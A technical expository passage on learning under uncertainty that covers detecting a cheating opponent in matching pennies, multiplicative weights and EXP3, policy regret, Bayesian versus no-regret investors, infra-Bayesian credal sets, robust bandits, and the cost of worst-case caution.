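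If the Matcher restarts its test every 100 rounds, the opponent can repeat this forever and take 2,400 pennies in 10,000 rounds. A single test on all 10,000 rounds would reject the model at 5,117 losses, so the opponent could take at most 232 pennies without being detected. The longer test makes steady cheating much harder to hide, but it may take longer to detect an opponent who has only just begun to cheat. To catch both, the Matcher would need tests over short and long periods, with stricter thresholds to allow for the extra tests.

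No test of past behaviour would catch a thief who imitates random loss for three years and then empties the warehouse in one night. The owner can only limit the loss by limiting how much is in the warehouse on any night.

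## Can an agent learn without assuming that the truth is among its hypotheses?

A learner that rejects its model still has to find a better one, and an opponent may be too complicated to model. A no-regret learner avoids this problem by comparing its own strategies without assuming anything about the opponent. An infra-Bayesian learner still has hypotheses about the world, but each can leave part of the world undescribed.

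### Multiplicative weights

The standard no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) surveys its uses in game theory, machine learning and other fields. The learner lists N strategies, each of which has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, and then does the following:

1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. Pick a strategy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it for one round.
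3. Work out what each strategy would have lost in that round, and multiply its weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive learning rate.
4. Return to step 2.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule with e^(−η × loss) in place of the likelihood. If the loss is log loss and η is 1, the two rules are identical.

Regret here is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single strategy in hindsight. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that after T rounds the expected regret is at most ln N/η + ηT/2. The best choice of η makes this

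√(2T ln N)

so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't assume that the losses follow any pattern. An opponent may know the algorithm and all its weights, as long as it can't foresee the random pick in step 2. No algorithm can guarantee much less. If every loss is a fair coin flip, any learner expects to lose T/2, but for large N and T the luckiest of the N strategies will beat that by about √(½T ln N), which is half the bound.

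Suppose the Matcher uses this algorithm for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, with "always heads" and "always tails" as its two strategies. The bound is 118 rounds, or 235 pennies, since losing a round instead of winning it costs two pennies. One of the two strategies must at least break even, so the Matcher expects to lose at most 235 pennies to any opponent, whereas it could lose all 10,000 when it modelled its opponent as a coin.

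The new Matcher does better because it reacts less sharply. When one side took the lead by a single round, the old Matcher switched to it completely, while the new one only raises that side's probability from 0.5 to 0.503. If an opponent always shows the side that the new Matcher is less likely to show, the opponent wins about 29 pennies in 10,000 rounds.

A longer list also lets the Matcher exploit patterns. There are 16 rules that choose a side based on what both players showed in the previous round. Including them all raises the bound to 471 pennies. But one of them, "show the opposite of what the opponent just showed", beats a strictly alternating opponent every time, so the Matcher would win at least about 9,500 pennies from such an opponent.

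Step 3 requires the learner to know what every strategy would have lost, but a robot that takes one route learns nothing about the others. For this case, the textbook describes an algorithm called EXP3, which divides each observed loss by the probability of choosing that action and records a loss of zero for the rest. If the robot takes a route one time in ten and loses 0.8, it records a loss of 8 for that route. It records zero for the route the other nine times, so the estimate is right on average. Estimating losses this way raises the bound by a factor of √N.

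### Opponents who would have answered differently

Regret compares the learner with fixed strategies on the history that actually occurred. That is reasonable for the weather, which the learner does not affect, but an opponent might have acted differently if the learner had.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns at least 1 more than cooperating in each round, whatever the other player does. A learner whose average regret goes to zero must therefore end up defecting in almost every round. Against tit for tat, it then earns about 1 per round, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 3. Its average regret is still close to zero because the regret calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed, and defecting is the best reply to an opponent who defects.

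Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the learner makes different moves but the opponent still reacts to the original ones. A learner could achieve low regret by provoking its opponent into making every option equally bad. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost by following a fixed strategy from the start, with the opponent reacting to that strategy.

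Policy regret is much harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing average policy regret, because an opponent may treat the learner well or badly forever based on the learner's first move, like the unforgiving players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a block of rounds and update on the block's average. With blocks of 20 rounds against tit for tat, cooperating averages at least 2.85 per round and defecting at most 1.2, so the learner learns that cooperation scores higher. For a fixed list of actions, this method gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). It doesn't help against a grim trigger, which defects forever once the learner has defected.

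The two kinds of regret can conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which a player whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching, while a player whose last two actions differed earns 0. The best plan is never to switch, which earns 1/2 a round. This plan has high ordinary regret, because switching would have earned 1 in any given round. Any player with low ordinary regret earns almost nothing.

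They argue that such opponents are unlikely when the other player pursues its own interests. They prove that if both players use no-regret algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, whose choices change little in response to a few moves, both kinds of average regret vanish. The players can still do badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners both end up defecting, and their average regret still vanishes because a few rounds of cooperation would hardly have changed the other's behaviour. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies policy regret to games in which a learner faces an opponent that responds to its recent policies.

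### Bayesian and no-regret investors

Easley and colleagues compare no-regret learning with Bayesian learning in a simplified asset market. In each period one of several states occurs, with fixed probabilities that the investors do not know. Each asset pays out in one state, and investors decide how to divide their wealth among the assets. An investor who knew the probabilities would make its wealth grow fastest by dividing it in proportion to them. Regret is measured in log wealth, so the difference between two investors' regrets, together with their starting wealth, determines the ratio of their wealth. An investor therefore keeps a lasting share of the market only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

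If a Bayesian's prior covers a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true probabilities, its expected total regret never exceeds a fixed constant. A no-regret learner's total regret keeps growing, and even logarithmic growth is enough to drive it out of the market. For example, suppose two states are equally likely and a no-regret investor estimates their probabilities with Laplace's rule. If both states occur equally often, then after 1,000 periods it will have about 1/25 of the wealth of an investor who started equally rich and knew the odds. After a million periods it will have about 1/800, even though its average regret per period will be tiny.

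The result reverses if the prior leaves out the true probabilities, because the Bayesian's regret then grows in proportion to time. A Bayesian whose best hypothesis assigns 51 percent to an event with a 50 percent chance loses half its wealth, relative to an investor who knows the odds, about every 3,500 periods. How long it can keep half the market depends on the competitor. Halving its error makes that time about four times as long against a Bayesian with the right hypothesis, eight times as long against a learner with logarithmic regret, and sixteen times as long against one whose regret grows like the square root of time. A Bayesian whose prior includes the truth still never converges if it randomly gives each new observation slightly too much or too little weight, even if the errors average out to zero.

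Easley and colleagues suggest two repairs. One adds a small amount, 1/t² in period t, to the weight of every hypothesis after each update. A warehouse robot that did this would put the probability of a thief at about 1 in 180,000 after fourteen quiet months, instead of at a number too small to store, and six thefts in a row would convince it. In the other repair, the learner invests as a Bayesian while running a no-regret algorithm in the background, and switches to that algorithm permanently if the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind. With the right prior, expected regret stays below a constant, and with a wrong one it grows at most like √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The second repair is especially useful because the learner doesn't have to think of the hypothesis it was missing.

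The states in this market don't depend on what anyone does, though, and the investors ignore their own effect on prices. The study therefore measures the harm from leaving out a probability distribution, which may be quite different from the harm from leaving out an opponent.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world is computationally simple. Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid this belief.

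An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. The set can give exact probabilities for one part of the world and leave another part unconstrained. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give the example of a household robot that can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities. It can describe the people around it only with a set of distributions, partly because they may react to what it did earlier.

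The agent values an action by its worst-case expected reward over the credal set C:

value of action a = minimum over P in C of E_P[reward from a]

The agent then picks the action with the highest worst-case value. Suppose the Matcher's hypothesis is that its opponent shows heads with probability at least 0.6 in every round. The worst case for showing heads is a probability of 0.6, which gives an expected 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 pennies. The worst case for showing tails is an opponent who always shows heads, which loses the Matcher one penny. The Matcher therefore shows heads and expects at least 0.2 pennies a round, without any model of how the opponent decides.

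If the Matcher's hypothesis allows the opponent to do anything, heads and tails are each worth −1 in the worst case. Tossing a fair coin is worth 0 against every opponent who can't foresee the toss, so the Matcher tosses a coin. This is its equilibrium strategy, and it finds it without having to include an opponent as complicated as itself in its beliefs. The need to include such an opponent makes the grain of truth problem so hard.

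Infra-Bayesian agents can still hold ordinary probabilities over several hypotheses, so they are not pessimistic about everything. If the Matcher gives 90 percent probability to "heads at least 60 percent of the time" and 10 percent to "anything", showing heads is worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.08, which is better than tossing a coin.

Applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set can make the agent regret an earlier choice. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture, and someone draws one ball. A £1 bet on "black or yellow" is worth 67p in the worst case and a bet on "red or yellow" only 33p, so the agent prefers the first. It then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If it applied Bayes' rule to each distribution, the first bet would now be worth nothing in the worst case and the second 33p, so it would regret its choice, although both bets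 would have paid the same on yellow. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by also tracking, for each distribution, the reward the agent had expected from outcomes that can no longer happen. With that reward included, the first bet is still worth 67p in the worst case and the second 33p. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

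### Omega's questions

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, who is very good at predicting the correct answers and how people will bet, chooses which question to ask. The other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

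Bob is a Bayesian with a single joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice of question. He assumes his own answer doesn't affect any of these. Whatever the distribution, some way of answering gives him at least an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, and he bets.

Omega foresees Bob's answers. Bob would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks one that he will get wrong. His true expected payoff is

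0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475

Changing his answers wouldn't help Bob. If he comes to believe that Omega prefers questions whose answer is no, he will answer no, and Omega will switch to questions whose answer is yes.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees that the four combinations are equally likely but makes no assumption about how Omega chooses its question. Her credal set contains every distribution that fits this description. Under one of them, Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever there is one, so planning to answer yes to both questions loses an average of $0.475. For each other pair of answers, some distribution in the set gives the same average loss. Declining is worth $0 under every distribution, so she declines.

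The example depends on Omega predicting the actual bets. If Ingrid could toss a coin that Omega couldn't foresee, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and betting would earn her 5 cents a round.

Bob could also stop losing money if he gave some weight to the hypothesis "when I bet against Omega, I win one time in four". This hypothesis takes almost no computing power, and even with a prior of one in a million it would become more probable than "I win half the time" after about 106 bets on average, when he would have lost about $50. But he would have to give up the assumption that Omega's question is unrelated to his answer, and somebody would have to think of the hypothesis first, whereas Ingrid doesn't need to guess how Omega will exploit her.

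### Robust bandits

Theorists use robust bandits to study whether an agent can learn which partial description is true, which a single bet can't show. A bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions. In a robust bandit, each hypothesis assigns every action a credal set of probability distributions over outcomes. An adversary picks the true hypothesis at the start. In every round, after the learner acts, the adversary may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that action, and may base its choice on everything so far. The learner then sees the outcome and receives a known reward for it.

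Kosoy and Pathak define regret after T rounds as

R_T = T × V* − E[total reward]

where V* is the highest worst-case expected reward that any action has under the true hypothesis. The learner thus competes with somebody who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do within it. If the Matcher's true hypothesis is "heads at least 60 percent of the time", V* is 0.2, and the Matcher has no regret if it averages 0.2 pennies a round.

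This standard is stronger than it looks, because several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose the class also contains "heads at least 90 percent of the time" and the opponent shows heads 95 percent of the time. Both hypotheses are then true, so a learner with low regret under every hypothesis must average at least about 0.8 pennies a round. Appel and Kosoy prove in general that such a learner does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

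The usual alternative is an agnostic guarantee, which ensures that the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in some class, whatever the environment. The multiplicative weights algorithm provides this guarantee for a short list of strategies. But Kosoy and Pathak note that in reinforcement learning such guarantees usually need an impractical amount of data.

The new definition has a drawback in repeated games. If the actions are single moves in the prisoner's dilemma, a hypothesis that covers tit for tat has to allow for the opponent defecting whichever move the learner makes. In the worst case, cooperating then yields 0 and defecting yields 1, so the learner defects, as the no-regret learner did. To discover that cooperation earns more, it would need actions that last for many rounds. The framework permits this, but the number of possible actions then grows very quickly.

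Kosoy and Pathak found a case where a computer can learn efficiently. The actions and the outcomes each form a ball in ordinary space, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. These equations leave some directions free for the adversary to exploit. The learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible, chooses the action that looks best under it, and widens the estimate when the results don't fit. It never has to learn about freedom that the adversary doesn't use.

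Their first algorithm played each action for a long block of fixed length and had regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to about √T by ending a block as soon as the results looked wrong. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this reduces regret over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000. The improved algorithm runs in polynomial time, and no learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

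Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For example, the outcomes could form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, or the actions could form a general shape with flat faces. In both cases, finding the best action is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where finding the best action is easy when the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

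### The price of caution

An agent that plans for the worst can miss good opportunities. Aryal and colleagues, who built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, tested it on two actions that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 action also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considered both safe and risky worlds possible but assigned them no probabilities. Bayesian agents started with a probability for each, and the table shows the results for those that always chose the action with the highest expected reward.

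| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times the regret of the Bayesian, because it spent nearly the whole run on the worse action. In mostly risky worlds, it did no better than a Bayesian with the right prior, but much better than one whose prior was off by a factor of 99. That Bayesian could have avoided the trap with a prior still far from the right one. The figures imply that, once it knew which action usually gave more reward, a probability of just over 4 percent for a risky world would have been enough.

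In another test, the agent knew only that one action gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. It always chose the second, and would have done so even if the first had given more reward for a thousand rounds. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make the first action look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched. That makes sense against Omega, but it seems a poor policy for an ordinary slot machine.

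Defenders of infra-Bayesianism can reply that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. A designer who expects the first action to be steady can add that as a hypothesis, and a learner with low regret will then exploit it if it is true. But the agent then depends again on the designer to include the right hypotheses.

### What the list must still contain

The guarantees for robust bandits require at least one true hypothesis in the class. That hypothesis can be far simpler than the world, which helps when the world contains other agents. Suppose all the warehouse robot's hypotheses let the nightly chance of a loss vary, but only between 0 and 0.2. The robot is less dogmatic than before, because these hypotheses cover many thieves, including some much cleverer than the robot, but they still rule out a thief who steals nine nights in ten.

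A designer can always add the hypothesis "anything may happen", which is never false. How much it helps depends on what the agent can guarantee without knowing anything. In matching pennies, it can guarantee breaking even on average by tossing a coin. In the warehouse, "anything" includes losing all the goods every night whatever the robot does, so under this hypothesis the robot can guarantee nothing and has no reason to prefer one action to another.

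Few results exist yet for full reinforcement learning, in which actions change the situation the agent faces later. Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for environments with few states and actions, improving on the earlier bound of order T^(2/3). But the environment restarts after every episode, so the agent can't make a permanent mistake. Their algorithm also isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match the √T rate. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent only on problems with a handful of hypotheses and no changing states, and its regret still grew in proportion to time.
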